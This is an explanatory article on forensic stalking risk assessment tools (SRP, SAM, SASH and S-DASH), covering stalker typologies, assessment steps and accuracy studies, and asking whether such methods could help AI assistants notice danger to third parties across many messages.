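# Can stalking risk assessment help AI assistants recognise danger to other people?

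## What is stalking risk assessment, and why would an AI assistant need it?

Stalking risk assessment is the practice of judging whether a person who stalks someone will carry on, start again after stopping, or become violent. Forensic psychologists and psychiatrists do this work for courts, parole boards and clinics, and some police forces use shorter versions to decide which reports need attention first. Specialist instruments date only from the late 2000s. The main ones are the Guidelines for Stalking Assessment and Management (SAM) and the Stalking Risk Profile (SRP). Both are meant for use after somebody has identified the stalker. An AI assistant (a conversational system such as ChatGPT or Claude), however, may exchange messages for weeks with a user whom nobody has reported, about a person who doesn't know the conversation is happening. It is not yet clear whether the professionals'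 methods would work in that setting.

### What counts as stalking

Stalking is repeated, unwanted intrusion into another person's life that causes fear or distress. Weekes and Storey (2025), in *Stalking*, find these elements in all the definitions, though legal details vary. American states, for example, disagree about whether the victim must feel fear. In the Australian state of Victoria, two acts, or one prolonged act, are enough to count as stalking.

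Stalking doesn't have to include any particular act. Phoning someone, looking at their social media and giving them a present are all legal, and Weekes and Storey say the offence lies in the pattern. The Victorian Law Reform Commission's *Nature and dynamics of stalking* describes a real case, with some details changed, of a man who pursued a woman for most of the year or so that he had known her. He declared his love and gave her gifts, and a shop assistant who sold him one of them would have noticed nothing wrong. He also followed her home repeatedly, assaulted her once, took her phone to search her texts, and told her that he would rape and kill her. She moved house several times, and when he couldn't find her after the latest move, his threats grew worse. At his bail application he still insisted that she was his partner.

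The case also shows escalation, which means the conduct against the person becomes more frequent, more intrusive or more violent. An observer needs to compare the conduct at two or more points in time to detect it.

Researchers call the period from the first unwanted intrusion to the most recent one a stalking episode. It is hard to tell when an episode has ended, because the stalker may only have paused. *The Predictive Validity of the Stalking Risk Profile in Everyday Practice* (2026) follows the convention that an episode is over after six months with no known stalking. Persistence means that stalking continues within an episode, while recurrence means that it starts again after an episode has ended, whether against the same person or someone new.

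In *Assessing and Managing the Risks in the Stalking Situation*, Mullen and colleagues (2006) report that nearly half of stalking episodes are bursts of intrusions, typically by a stranger, that last no more than two weeks. People who continue past two weeks usually go on for many months. Duration varies widely even among serious cases. In *An Examination of Predictive Validity and Change in Risk Factors for Stalking*, Penney, Ulrich and Maheandiran (2023) describe 86 Canadian forensic psychiatric patients whose stalking had lasted six months on average, with a range of one to 990 days.

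Stalking is common. Britain's Office for National Statistics (ONS) estimates from its survey for the year to March 2026 that 3.9% of people aged 16 and over in England and Wales, about 1.9 million, had experienced it in the previous twelve months. Police there recorded 142,918 stalking offences in the year to June 2026. The first figure counts people and the second counts offences, but the gap suggests that most stalking is never recorded by police as stalking. In the United States, about one in five women and one in ten men have experienced stalking in their lifetime, according to the CDC's *About Stalking*.

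Most of these people are never assaulted, as Mullen and colleagues point out, but living in prolonged fear is damaging in itself. The Victorian commission lists depression, anxiety, post-traumatic stress and sleep disorders among the effects, and describes people who change their routines, withdraw from others, leave a job or a course, or move away. Mullen and colleagues therefore count three risks to the person pursued: the stalking may continue or recur, it may do serious psychological and social damage, and it may escalate to physical or sexual assault. An assessor who looked only for signs of violence would miss most of the harm.

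### Danger spread over many messages

Suppose a user asks an assistant for help with a letter of apology to a former girlfriend. A few days later, the same user asks why somebody might stop answering texts. Over the following weeks, the user asks how to work out where a photograph was taken, when a particular gym opens, and whether a court order against contact would cover a wedding that both of them will attend. Plenty of harmless people ask each of these things. A safety check that assessed each message separately would probably pass them all, and would be right to do so on that evidence, but anyone who read all the messages in order would be uneasy.

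A third party is anyone other than the user and the assistant whom the user might harm. The target is the person the user is stalking or threatening, here the former girlfriend. Secondary targets are the target's relatives or partners whom the user also threatens. *What is Stalking?*, a web page by the developers of the Stalking Risk Profile, gives the example of a victim's partner, whom the stalker may assault instead of the victim. In the invented case, a new boyfriend would face this risk, and the user might mention only his name.

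Police forces have had the same difficulty with single incidents. Responding to findings that upheld a complaint about the policing of stalking, Baroness Newlove, the Victims' Commissioner, blamed part of the failure on officers "viewing incidents in isolation" and missing the wider pattern and its cumulative effect. An officer who takes a report of three text messages may not know that a colleague took a report of a slashed tyre in May. An assistant could in principle do better, because a long conversation, or a history saved between conversations, puts many of the events in one place. Chatbot conversations have already figured in court cases about stalking.

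But an assistant hears from the person who may be doing the stalking, whereas police usually hear first from the target. Mullen and colleagues caution that stalkers often lack insight into their behaviour and tend to deny, minimise and rationalise it. They usually blame their troubles on the target's ill will or on meddling outsiders. Clinicians therefore compare what a stalker tells them with witness statements, victim impact reports and judges' sentencing remarks, but an assistant usually has only the user's account.

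### Screening, assessment and management

People often use "risk assessment" to refer to three different tasks. Screening identifies the cases that need a closer look. Assessment establishes how serious a known case is, and in what way. Management is what people then do about it, such as treatment, supervision, a safety plan for the target, or an arrest.

A screening tool has to work quickly, with little information, for users without specialist training. The Screening Assessment for Stalking and Harassment (SASH), a screen designed for the police, has at most 16 questions. The developers' page about it, the Stalking Risk Profile's *Screening Assessment for Stalking and Harassment (SASH)*, describes an aid to setting priorities and strongly recommends a fuller assessment whenever the result is moderate or high concern. A high result is therefore a reason to find out more before concluding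 that the person is dangerous.

A full assessment takes far longer. Mullen and colleagues describe interviews, psychological tests of factors such as anger, personality and attachment, and a search through any records assessors can obtain. They add that assessors have to repeat the assessment because risk rises and falls as people and circumstances change. Penney and colleagues tested this by re-rating changeable factors, such as current symptoms and substance use, every year. The ratings changed significantly, and the updated scores on two of the study's three instruments helped to predict further stalking. This is relevant to AI assistants because a user may return to one every day, while a clinician may see the same person a few times a year.

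Neither task is of much use without management. Forensicare, Victoria's public forensic mental health service, told the Victorian Law Reform Commission that an instrument is useful only if agencies can recognise stalking in the first place and high-risk cases then receive effective help or control. The commission's *How can police identify the risk of serious harm in stalking situations?* records a sharp disagreement among experts over whether police should use a screening tool. The Dutch national police had used the SASH since 2017, and a small amount of evaluation had shown encouraging results. But the commission wanted more research before police in Victoria adopted such tools, and it held that using them to decide on arrest or other measures that put a person's liberty at stake could not be justified.

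An assistant that noticed a worrying pattern would be screening, which would be harder for it than for a police officer because nobody has complained. Its operator might flag the conversation, which automatically marks it for closer examination. Telling the police about the user would be management. Going straight from the flag to the police would skip the assessment, the step where most of the specialist knowledge is used.

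### Structured professional judgement

There are two main ways to assess risk from facts about a person. The older instruments, which spread from the mid-1980s, are actuarial. Their developers take a large group of offenders, record many possible risk factors for each, and test statistically which factors go with later offending. They assign points to those factors, and a new person's total places them in a band with a known rate of reoffending. Two assessors with the same facts should reach the same score.

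The SAM and the SRP use structured professional judgement instead. A trained assessor goes through a fixed list of risk factors, drawn from research and clinical experience, and rates each one as absent, possibly or partly present, or present. The assessor then judges the overall risk as low, moderate or high, without a scoring formula. The list keeps the assessor from forgetting to ask about something important, and the final judgement can take account of facts that aren't on it. For example, two men might have identical ratings on every factor, but one has just learned the target's new address and the other has moved abroad with a new partner. A formula built only on those factors would give them the same score, but an assessor can rate the first man higher.

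Because of that freedom, assessors may weigh the same facts differently. Researchers who study these instruments often convert the ratings to 0, 1 and 2 and add them up, to check whether more risk factors generally go with a higher judgement and to test how well the total predicts further stalking. Assessors do not use the total in practice. A "high" judgement does not stand for a percentage, and *The Predictive Validity of the Stalking Risk Profile in Everyday Practice* recommends wording it as a comparison, for instance as higher concern than for other people with a history of stalking.

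Critics object that both methods apply facts about groups to individuals. The Victorian commission adds that the groups studied have been mostly white and male, and often in institutions, so the tools may overestimate risk among Aboriginal people in particular. It also cites a judge's observation that serious events are rare and depend heavily on circumstances that nobody can predict.

### How to measure accuracy

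The usual measures are easier to follow with an invented group of 1,000 known stalkers, 260 of whom stalk again. The base rate, meaning the share of a group in which the outcome occurs, is then 26%. This is realistic, since Penney and colleagues cite an Australian study of 241 people in which the rate was 26.4%. An assessor then rates all 1,000 and flags everyone whose risk seems raised.

| | Stalk again | Do not stalk again | Total |
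|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 182 | 333 | 515 |
| Not flagged | 78 | 407 | 485 |
| Total | 260 | 740 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of people with the outcome whom the method flags. Here it is 70%, so the assessor flags 182 of the 260 and misses 78. Specificity is the share of people without the outcome whom the method does not flag. Here it is 55%, so the assessor wrongly flags 333 of the 740 and does not flag the other 407. The false positive rate is one minus specificity, or 45%.

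Both measures start from what later happened, which nobody knows on the day of the assessment. A person who has to act on a flag needs to know how likely a flagged person is to stalk again. This is the positive predictive value. Of the 515 flagged people, 182 stalk again, or 35%, so nearly two flags in three are false alarms. The negative predictive value is the share of unflagged people who do not stalk again, which is 407 of 485, or 84%. That is only 10 percentage points above the 74% for the whole group, and about one unflagged person in six does stalk again.

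The method is still better than chance. Of 515 people picked at random, about 134 would have stalked again, compared with 182 of the 515 picked using the method. Whether identifying 48 more people justifies using the method depends on what happens to the people it flags. Giving 333 people a second interview they did not need would be tolerable, but arresting them needlessly would not.

The predictive values also depend on the group. In symbols, with *b* for the base rate:

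positive predictive value = (sensitivity × *b*) ÷ (sensitivity × *b* + false positive rate × (1 − *b*))

With the figures above, this is 0.182 ÷ (0.182 + 0.333), or 35%. If *b* is smaller and the method stays the same, there are fewer true alarms and more false ones. A value measured among known stalkers therefore cannot be assumed to hold for the general public.

Sensitivity and specificity also depend on the cutoff the assessor chooses. Flagging moderate as well as high ratings identifies more of the people who will stalk again, but also wrongly flags more of those who won't. To compare instruments without choosing a cutoff, researchers use the AUC ("area under the curve"), the chance that a randomly chosen person with the outcome has a higher rating than a randomly chosen person without it, counting ties as half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Since the AUC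 measures only how well an instrument ranks people, two groups with the same AUC can have very different numbers of false alarms.

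## What do the instruments ask about, and why does motive matter?

Assessors rate a list of risk factors, and the two full instruments differ in how those factors are chosen. An assessor who uses the Stalking Risk Profile (SRP) first works out why the person is stalking, and the motive determines some of the factors to rate. An assessor who uses the Guidelines for Stalking Assessment and Management (SAM) rates the same 30 factors in every case. Police officers and targets have much shorter lists, which they can fill in with what they know on the day of the first report.

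### Five motives

The SRP's five types come from a forensic clinic in Victoria. Paul Mullen, Michele Pathé and colleagues described them in *Study of Stalkers* (1999), which covered 145 people, nearly all referred by courts, community corrections, police or doctors. Each had made at least ten unwanted approaches or communications over at least four weeks. The clinicians grouped the stalkers by the context in which the stalking began and what they wanted from it.

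Rejected stalkers, 52 of the 145, start stalking after a close relationship breaks down. They want the relationship back, or revenge for losing it, and many swing between the two. The target is usually a former partner, but a few people in the study pursued a mother, a friend or a colleague. The invented user who went from an apology letter to questions about a former girlfriend's gym would fit this type. According to the Stalking Risk Profile's *Types of Stalking*, a web page by the instrument's developers, prolonged stalking can become a substitute for the lost relationship because it lets the stalker keep feeling close to the target.

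Intimacy seekers pursue someone they regard as their true love but have no relationship with. Their targets are mostly strangers, acquaintances and professional contacts. Of the 49 intimacy seekers, 27 had erotomania, the delusion that the target loved them in return. For example, a patient might write to a doctor every day and interpret the lack of reply as secret devotion.

The 22 incompetent suitors also approached strangers and acquaintances, but they wanted a date or a sexual encounter and knew that the other person did not return their interest. A man who asks the same barista out every morning, months after her first refusal, would fit this type. Incompetent suitors don't notice the target's distress or don't care about it, in some cases because of an intellectual disability or the social difficulties that can come with autism. They usually give up quite soon, and many start again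 with somebody else.

The 16 resentful stalkers set out to frighten a person they thought had wronged them. One man stalked a doctor who he believed had failed to diagnose his wife's cervical cancer. Half of them, though, had no particular enemy and chose their targets at random. One, who had just suffered a humiliating professional rejection, saw a young woman in the street and pursued her because she looked attractive, wealthy and happy. Resentful stalkers often present themselves as the real victims, fighting back against a person or organisation that oppresses them.

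The last six were predatory stalkers, men who were preparing a sexual attack. A predatory stalker usually targets a woman he doesn't know, and she may be unaware that he is watching her. One of these men had equipped an isolated house and obtained ether and ropes, and was about to abduct the woman he had been stalking when he sought help.

These numbers are a poor guide to how common each motive is among stalkers in general, because a specialist clinic sees more severe cases and more people with obvious mental disorders. The types also overlap. For example, a former husband who wants only revenge has much in common with a resentful stalker, and *Study of Stalkers* acknowledges that placing someone in a group is a matter of judgement.

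Motive matters because the same fact can suggest more danger with one motive and less with another. An assessor would normally be reassured if a stalker showed some concern for the target's feelings. *Assessing and Managing the Risks in the Stalking Situation*, the 2006 article that first outlined the SRP, makes an exception for resentful stalkers, because knowing that the target is suffering encourages them. The article also suggests that the effect of psychotic illness depends on motive. Delusions of persecution probably make a resentful stalker more likely to be violent, by adding fear and anger, while erotomanic delusions may make an intimacy seeker less so, because a person who is certain of being loved can be patient. Both suggestions rest largely on clinical experience.

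Motive also affects what is likely to stop the stalking. In the 1999 study, many rejected stalkers stopped because of fines or the prospect of prison, although usually not those who were fighting over custody of children or were morbidly jealous. Intimacy seekers were largely unmoved by the courts, and often saw even imprisonment as something they had to endure for true love. Legal sanctions tended to inflame resentful stalkers. These were early impressions from treatment rather than trial results, but they suggest that a stern warning could make some stalkers worse, even if it stops others.

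### Sorting by relationship

A simpler way to classify stalkers is by their prior relationship, if any, with the target. *The RECON Typology of Stalking* (Mohandie, Meloy and colleagues, 2006) uses four such groups (RECON stands for "relationship and context"). In its 1,005 North American cases, half of the stalkers had been sexually intimate with the target, 13% were acquaintances, 27% pursued public figures they did not know, and 10% pursued private strangers. The sample was not random. The files came from prosecutors, a large police department, the researchers themselves and the security department of an entertainment corporation, which probably explains why so many targets were famous.

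*Classification systems for stalking behavior* (2014) lists both systems among the three predominant typologies. RECON's advantage is that the relationship is usually on record, whereas an assessor has to infer a motive. The relationship also helps indicate danger, since former intimates posed the highest risk of threats and violence in this sample and stalkers of public figures the lowest. But RECON groups very different people together. A man who keeps asking his neighbour for a date and a man who is punishing his neighbour over a fence are both acquaintances, and a plan that suited one would not suit the other.

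The SRP's developers call the relationship a useful starting point, and in their own typology they consider it after context and motive. The 2006 article includes a chart for working out the probable type from the limited information that a target usually has, so a first guess at the motive doesn't require a full clinical file.

### An SRP assessment in six steps

*Assessing and Managing the Risks in the Stalking Situation* was an early outline, and the finished manual followed in 2009. *The Predictive Validity of the Stalking Risk Profile in Everyday Practice* describes the procedure clinicians now follow, which begins with deciding which of the five types fits the case.

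The second step is to choose the domains, or separate kinds of risk. The assessor considers persistence if the episode is still going on and recurrence if it has ended. They judge recurrence separately for the same target and for a new one. Two other domains are violence and the psychological and social damage that stalkers do to themselves. Violence here means using physical force to hurt or coerce the target, or trying to do so with a weapon. For targets who are public figures, the Stalking Risk Profile website lists two more domains, escalation and disruption.

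In the third step, the assessor rates between 32 and 40 risk factors. The number depends on the motive and the domains chosen, because some factors apply to everybody and others only to one type. The assessor can mark a factor as unknown if the evidence is missing, or omit it if it makes no sense in the case, such as access to shared children when the two people never had a relationship.

Some of the risk factors in the 2006 article concern the person's past: whether they have stalked before, how many methods they have used, whether they have broken court orders, and whether they have trespassed or hacked into the target's computer. Others concern their present state, including anger, attitude to the target, and the social skills needed to move on to someone new. A third set concerns future hazards, such as shared custody, a home close to the target's, or a large collection of mementoes.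 This set also includes isolation, because a stalker without friends or family has nobody to tell them that their behaviour is unacceptable.

In the fourth step, the assessor judges the risk in each domain as low, moderate or high. Five of the factors in the violence domain are "red flags", and under the instructions the risk of violence would usually be high if even one is present. The word "usually" leaves the assessor some room to disagree, but reassuring answers about the other factors, however many, should not override that default.

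Next the assessor writes a formulation, an explanation of how the stalking started, what keeps it going and what might make it worse. The 2006 article recommends sharing it with the stalker as part of the treatment, unless the person is too unwell. The last step is the plan, for which the assessor has to ask whether serious harm is so close, or so hard to prevent, that control must come first, through the criminal courts or mental health law.

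The domains are separate because different factors are linked to different outcomes, which a single overall rating would hide. Mullen and colleagues' clinical impression in 2006 was that rejected stalkers were at high risk in every domain. Intimacy seekers persisted and came back to the same target but rarely assaulted anyone. Incompetent suitors soon gave up on one person but were likely to bother another. With predatory stalkers, the concern was almost entirely about assault. An overall rating of "moderate" could describe intimacy seekers and incompetent suitors equally well, but the person who needs protection is the current target in the first case and someone the stalker may not have met in the second.

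The SRP includes a judgement about harm to the stalker because stalking can take over the stalker's life, using up time and money, driving away friends and ending in a criminal conviction. Its developers do not intend this judgement to predict further stalking. A clinician treating a stalker has duties to the patient as well as concern for the target. The 2006 article argues that paying attention to both kinds of harm eases the conflict between the two, since both people would be better off if the stalking stopped.

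### The SAM's thirty factors

The SAM appeared in 2008, a year before the SRP. *The development and validation of the guidelines for stalking assessment and management* (Kropp, Hart and colleagues, 2011) describes the SAM as the first risk assessment instrument designed specifically for stalking. Assessors do not have to choose a type of stalker to use it. *Forecasting Stalking Recidivism Using the Guidelines for Stalking Assessment and Management (SAM)* (Coupland, Storey and colleagues, 2023) lists its 30 factors, which fall into three groups of ten.

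Factors about the nature of the stalking cover what the person has done, from communicating about the target, communicating with the target, approaching and making direct contact, to intimidation, threats and physical violence. The other three factors are whether the stalking is persistent, whether it is escalating, and whether the person has violated supervision terms, such as bail or probation conditions, as part of it.

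Perpetrator factors describe the person's state of mind and circumstances. The first four are being angry, obsessed, irrational and unrepentant. The others are an antisocial lifestyle, distress, and problems with substance use, with work or money, with intimate relationships, and with other relationships.

The last ten factors concern the target's vulnerability, meaning anything that makes it harder for targets to protect themselves. They include an unsafe home, a lack of resources, problems in caring for dependants and inconsistent behaviour towards the stalker. For example, someone who ignores twenty calls and then answers one, hoping to end the matter politely, has done nothing wrong, but the stalker may conclude that calling repeatedly gets an answer.

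As with the SRP, the assessment has six steps. After collecting the information, the assessor rates whether each factor is present, once for the current pattern of stalking and once for the time before it. The assessor can also add factors specific to the case. The third step is to explain the stalking by deciding which perpetrator and target factors played a part in it. Motive matters here because it affects which factors are relevant. Money problems, for instance, may help explain why a man is stalking the manager who dismissed him, but may have no part in another man's stalking.

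The assessor then describes what could plausibly happen next. Palo Alto University's *Stalking Assessment & Management (SAM)*, a guide for practitioners, suggests that one scenario might repeat the past behaviour, another might be the worst case, and a third might vary what has happened so far. For each scenario the assessor considers what the stalker would do, how serious it would be, how soon and how often it might happen, and how likely it is. The fifth step is a plan for monitoring, treatment, supervision and the target's safety.

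The assessment ends with five summary ratings, each low, moderate or high. Case prioritisation is how much effort is needed to prevent further stalking. Two ratings cover the risk that the stalking will continue in any form and the risk of serious physical harm, which means violence that could kill. The other two are how urgently someone needs to act and how reasonable the target's fear is. Fear can be greater than the evidence supports, but a target may also be less afraid than the assessor thinks wise, which matters for safety planning.

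### Short tools for police and targets

Neither full instrument is practical at a police station's front desk. The SASH is for that setting and for health and security staff who have no specialist to call on. It has 13 questions for every case and three more for cases involving former partners. According to the Victorian Law Reform Commission, several of the general questions are about conduct: threats or aggression, unauthorised entry, damage or theft, breaches of legal boundaries, and escalation. Others cover the stalker's history and condition: earlier stalking, earlier violence, mental health, substance use and significant losses. There is also a question about contact the two people cannot avoid, and one about "last-resort thinking", the belief that no other way out remains.

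The answers lead to a low, moderate or high level of concern, and each police force decides how to respond. Victoria Police has begun a trial at two stations for stalking outside families and intimate relationships. Local detectives take over the high-risk cases, while front-line officers handle the rest, with detectives overseeing the moderate ones. In 3AW's radio item *The new tool Victoria Police are using to target stalkers*, Assistant Commissioner Lauren Callaway said that an officer has a "stop it conversation" with the stalker in low cases, and that people in moderate and high cases "will face criminal charges". This use of the tool goes further than the developers' description of the SASH as a way to set priorities and decide who needs a fuller assessment. It is also hard to reconcile with the commission's view that risk tools should not inform arrests, although a charge would still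 need evidence of an offence.

Britain has a different short tool, the S-DASH, which is written from the target's point of view. It grew partly out of research by Sheridan and Roberts. Their *Key questions to consider in stalking cases* (2011) used detailed answers from 1,565 stalking victims to find questions that would help police recognise dangerous stalkers. Paladin, a charity that supports victims, publishes a version that targets can complete themselves, the *Risk Screening Checklist (S-DASH) for ALL Stalking Cases*. It has 12 yes-or-no questions, with space for details.

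The first question is "Are you very frightened?" The next covers any history of domestic abuse, stalking or harassment. Questions 3 to 6 cover damage to property, uninvited appearances more than three times a week, following or loitering, and threats of physical or sexual violence. Three more cover whether the stalker has harassed other people, been violent towards them, or persuaded them to help, knowingly or not. The final questions are about drugs and alcohol, threats or attempts at suicide, and past violence.

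Paladin's version produces no score. Paladin advises anyone who answers yes to report the stalking to the police, with a copy of the checklist, and offers advice from its own specialists. The wider DASH model, which includes these questions, grades risk as standard, medium or high. But *Assessing the Severity of Stalking Behaviour* cites the police inspectorate's caution that the S-DASH may not be a risk assessment tool, and may instead measure how likely the stalking is to continue. A target who answers yes even once has good reason to seek help, but that answer does not show that the stalker is dangerous.

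### The evidence behind the ratings

The instruments are only lists, and an assessor needs a good deal of evidence to fill in the longer ones. At the Melbourne clinic in *The Predictive Validity of the Stalking Risk Profile in Everyday Practice*, clinicians interviewed the person being assessed, spoke to third parties, and read other material that usually included the formal record of offences. About 88% of the 217 people assessed there came from probation services, so in most cases the justice system had already established much about them. In Coupland and colleagues' study, researchers rated the SAM from clinic files that typically held police accounts of the offence, criminal records, interviews with the target and any available medical records.

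Information about the target is the hardest to get. Penney and colleagues left out the SAM's ten target factors because their files seldom had enough detail. The 2006 article advises clinicians who are assessing a stalker not to ask the target for this information. The target is likely to feel that the clinician is acting for the stalker, and the stalker may take the contact as proof that the matter is a misunderstanding between two people in a relationship. Clinicians instead rely on statements the target has already given to police or courts.

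Training matters as much as access to files. The 51 clinicians in the Melbourne study had all attended a two-day SRP workshop and then used the instrument under supervision. In 2026 the developers were offering the workshop online in four half-day sessions. SAM users don't have to complete a particular course, which Palo Alto University considers a weakness. According to the Stalking Risk Profile website, large organisations that want to adopt the SASH must sign an agreement and commit to training their staff. *The Right Tool for the Job* reports that training people before they start to use a risk tool is a key determinant of how well it works. Much of this training is about recognising stalking, because an officer who hasn't noticed a pattern has no reason to use the form.

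| Instrument | Purpose | User | Information needed | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SRP | Full assessment of a known stalker, organised by motive | Trained psychologists and psychiatrists | Interview, offence records, accounts from other people | Low, moderate or high risk in each domain; an explanation; a plan |
| SAM | Full assessment of the stalking, the stalker and the target | Forensic clinicians, police, prison and probation staff, victim services | Police reports, criminal record, target's statements, medical records | Scenarios, a plan and five summary ratings |
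| SASH | Deciding which reports need attention first | Trained police, health and security staff | What is usually available at the first report | Low, moderate or high concern |
| S-DASH | Helping targets and police to notice warning signs | The target, or police questioning the target | The target's own knowledge | Yes-or-no answers with details; a yes is a reason to seek help |

### Where an assistant would fit

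An AI assistant's position is more like the front-desk officer's than the clinician's. It has one person's account, no criminal record or medical file, and no way to interview anyone else. It also deals with a huge number of people, most of whom are no danger to anyone. The SASH's questions draw on what officers usually know at a first report, and a worrying result leads to a closer look by someone better informed. An assistant could reasonably aim for that kind of result. It could not produce a proper SRP judgement, which a trained clinician makes after weighing evidence the assistant lacks. Both full instruments are also meant for adults with a history of stalking, so using one on a user because of a few odd questions would mean assuming that history without evidence of it.

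The likeness to police screening is limited because an officer, unlike an assistant, can telephone a witness or search a database for earlier reports. An assistant that is talking to the stalker cannot answer the first S-DASH question, since only the target knows how frightened she is. It also cannot take a user's word for who is stalking whom, because a resentful stalker might sincerely answer yes to half of Paladin's questions. Twelve of the 145 people in *Study of Stalkers* had started spurious legal actions, in some cases accusing the target of stalking or harassment to pre-empt a complaint.

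The experts who advised the Victorian Law Reform Commission considered it harder to recognise that behaviour is stalking than to rate the risk. An assistant would have to recognise it from the user's side of the story before any of the SASH's questions applied.

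## How accurate are the instruments?

Assessors who use the SRP or the SAM can usually rank known stalkers by risk better than chance, but they also raise many false alarms. Most of the evidence comes from six follow-up studies, the largest with 241 people. Violence was so rare in these studies that only one provides much evidence on how well either instrument predicts it.

### SRP judgements in a working clinic

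Researchers often test a risk instrument by rating old case files and then looking up what happened. *The Predictive Validity of the Stalking Risk Profile in Everyday Practice* reports a more realistic test, which used judgements that clinicians had made in their routine work. The researchers followed the 217 people assessed, most of them on probation, for four years and looked for new police charges.

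Clinicians had rated the risk of violence as moderate or high for every person whom police later charged with stalking violence, so sensitivity was 100%. But they had given the same ratings to about half of the people who faced no such charge, a false positive rate of about 50%.

The number of violent cases is small and slightly uncertain. The article gives it as nine people in one place and as 5.45% of the sample in another. Nine people are 4.1% of 217, whereas 5.45% of 217 would be about twelve. Nine is 5.45% of 165, so the percentage may refer to a smaller group, perhaps those with complete data, but that is a guess. With nine cases, the results look roughly like this:

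| Judgement of violence risk | Charged with stalking violence | Not charged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate or high | 9 | 104 | 113 |
| Low | 0 | 104 | 104 |
| Total | 9 | 208 | 217 |

About 8% of the people judged to be at moderate or high risk were later charged with violence, or about 10% if there were twelve cases. Measured by police charges, roughly nine in ten of these warnings were false alarms. The SRP's instructions make some overcaution likely, because a single red flag is usually enough for a judgement of high risk.

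The low judgements look more useful. Police brought no violence charges against the 104 or so people judged low risk, so a probation service might reasonably use the SRP to decide who doesn't need its closest supervision. But violence was rare overall, and a person picked at random already had a 96% chance of avoiding such a charge. Nine cases are also too few to show that clinicians never miss anyone. If the true sensitivity were 80%, they would still catch all nine about one time in seven.

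Judgements about persistence were much less informative. Their sensitivity was 80 to 90%, but their specificity was only 25 to 30%, so clinicians also flagged 70 to 75% of the people who were not charged with further stalking. If 26% of a group stalk again, as in an earlier study of the SRP, these figures imply that 27 to 31% of the flagged people would do so, which is at most five percentage points above the rate for the whole group.

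### Two earlier tests of the SRP

*The Reliability and Predictive Validity of the Stalking Risk Profile* (McEwan, Shea, Daffern and colleagues, 2018) covers 241 adults, 91% of them men, at a community forensic service in Australia. Some had a Stalking Risk Profile (SRP) from their original assessment, and researchers rated the others from files. According to the SRP website, the outcome data came from police databases. Four of the six researchers had helped to write the SRP.

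Over the full follow-up (median just over three years), the separate judgements had AUCs of 0.66 to 0.68. Penney and colleagues cite 0.68 to 0.73 for the same study. They also note that persistence and recurrence judgements predicted better together than separately, which probably explains the higher figures.

The results were weaker in the short term, which makes the SRP harder to rely on for immediate decisions. At six months, only the judgements about stalking a new target were better than chance, with an AUC of 0.75. Stalkers judged high-risk returned to their original targets two to four times as often as those judged low-risk, but there may have been too few new incidents by then for a reliable test.

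In the third study, Penney, Ulrich and Maheandiran (2023) rated the records of 86 patients in the forensic service of a large Toronto psychiatric hospital. Nearly all had a psychotic disorder, and courts had found 93% of the patients not criminally responsible for an offence. Although many were on secure wards, 35% stalked somebody during the study, mostly by phone or online. The combined SRP judgement of future stalking of the same target had an AUC of 0.72.

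The article also gives a sensitivity of 46.2% and a specificity of 50.0% for this judgement. An assessor who tossed a coin would do slightly better than that, so the two figures cannot come from the same cutoff. They make sense if the researchers counted only high ratings for sensitivity and only low ratings for specificity. The published percentages then imply these numbers for the 80 patients in the analysis:

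| SRP judgement | Patients | Stalked again | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 33 | 6 | 18% |
| Moderate | 31 | 8 | 26% |
| High | 16 | 12 | 75% |
| Total | 80 | 26 | 33% |

If a hospital acted only on high judgements, it would find 12 of the 26 patients who stalked again and wrongly flag 4 of the other 54. If it also acted on moderate judgements, it would find 20 of the 26 but wrongly flag 27 of the 54. The high judgements provide most of the useful information here, and the moderate group stalked again less often than the patients as a whole. The 2026 figures for violence include the moderate cases, which probably explains some of the false alarms.

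### The SAM's scores and its overall ratings

In two of four studies of the SAM, a sum of the risk factors predicted further stalking while the assessors' overall ratings did not.

Foellmi, Rosenfeld and Galietta (2016), in *Assessing risk for recidivism in individuals convicted of stalking offenses*, followed 89 people in New York City who had entered a university treatment programme after a conviction for stalking or harassment. Over an average of two and a half years, about 35% stalked again. Each extra point on the SAM was associated with an 11 to 15% higher rate of further stalking, depending on the scale. The interviewers' ratings of low, moderate and high did not separate those who stalked again from those who didn't.

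Shea and colleagues (2018) got more encouraging results in an Australian study that rated the SAM from the files of people seen by a community forensic service. Penney and colleagues give the sample size as 146 and Coupland and colleagues give it as 131, but both say that about 30% stalked again over roughly six years. The overall rating for continued stalking had an AUC of 0.76. People with high ratings were five to nine times more likely to stalk the same target again, apparently compared with people rated low.

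Coupland and colleagues had the longest follow-up, searching police records for a median of 13.5 years after 100 people were discharged from an outpatient forensic clinic in British Columbia. In that time, 45 came to police attention for stalking again. The three main overall ratings did not predict this at five, ten or twenty years. But the researchers also built a composite score by multiplying each factor's rating for the recent stalking by its rating for earlier periods, then adding up the results. They divided the sample into five bands by this score, and each step up a band was associated with a 73% higher rate of further stalking over five years and a 36% higher rate over twenty.

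The composite's success may depend on that scoring rule, so it needs a test on new cases. Coupland's doctoral thesis, *Stalking and violence* (2018), covers the 106 people from whom the article later drew its 100, and found that the SAM's total scores did not predict further stalking. Multiplying gives extra weight to people who have the same problem in both periods. That may suit persistent stalkers, but nobody uses the SAM that way in practice.

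The overall ratings may have performed poorly for several reasons. In the British Columbia study, 88 of the 100 people had a moderate or high rating for continued stalking, which left little room to distinguish among them. A three-level scale also discards much of what an assessor knows. Hostility to the instrument is an unlikely explanation for the null result, since two of the four researchers receive royalties from the SAM. The ratings did work in Shea's study and in the Toronto study, where the rating for stalking the same target had an AUC of 0.73. Together, the studies do not show that SAM users consistently do better than a simple sum of the risk factors.

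Only Coupland and colleagues tested the ten factors about the target's vulnerability. Of all 30 factors, the target's distress had the strongest link with further stalking. Neither escalation of the stalking nor physical violence towards the target had a significant link. The study ran 90 separate tests on 100 people, so a few of the results are probably due to chance. Still, the other studies may have underrated the SAM by leaving out the ten factors about the target.

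| Study | Instrument and sample | Follow-up | Outcome and base rate | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McEwan and colleagues | SRP; 241 people at an Australian forensic service | Median 3.3 years | Stalking in police records; 26% | AUC 0.66 to 0.68 for separate judgements |
| Penney and colleagues | SRP, SAM and a general violence tool; 86 Canadian forensic patients | Up to 4 years | Stalking in hospital and review board records; 35% | AUC 0.72 to 0.73 for overall judgements |
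| *The Predictive Validity of the Stalking Risk Profile in Everyday Practice* | SRP; 217 people at an Australian forensic service | 4 years | Police charges; about 4% for stalking violence | Violence: sensitivity 100%, specificity about 50%. Persistence: 80 to 90% and 25 to 30% |
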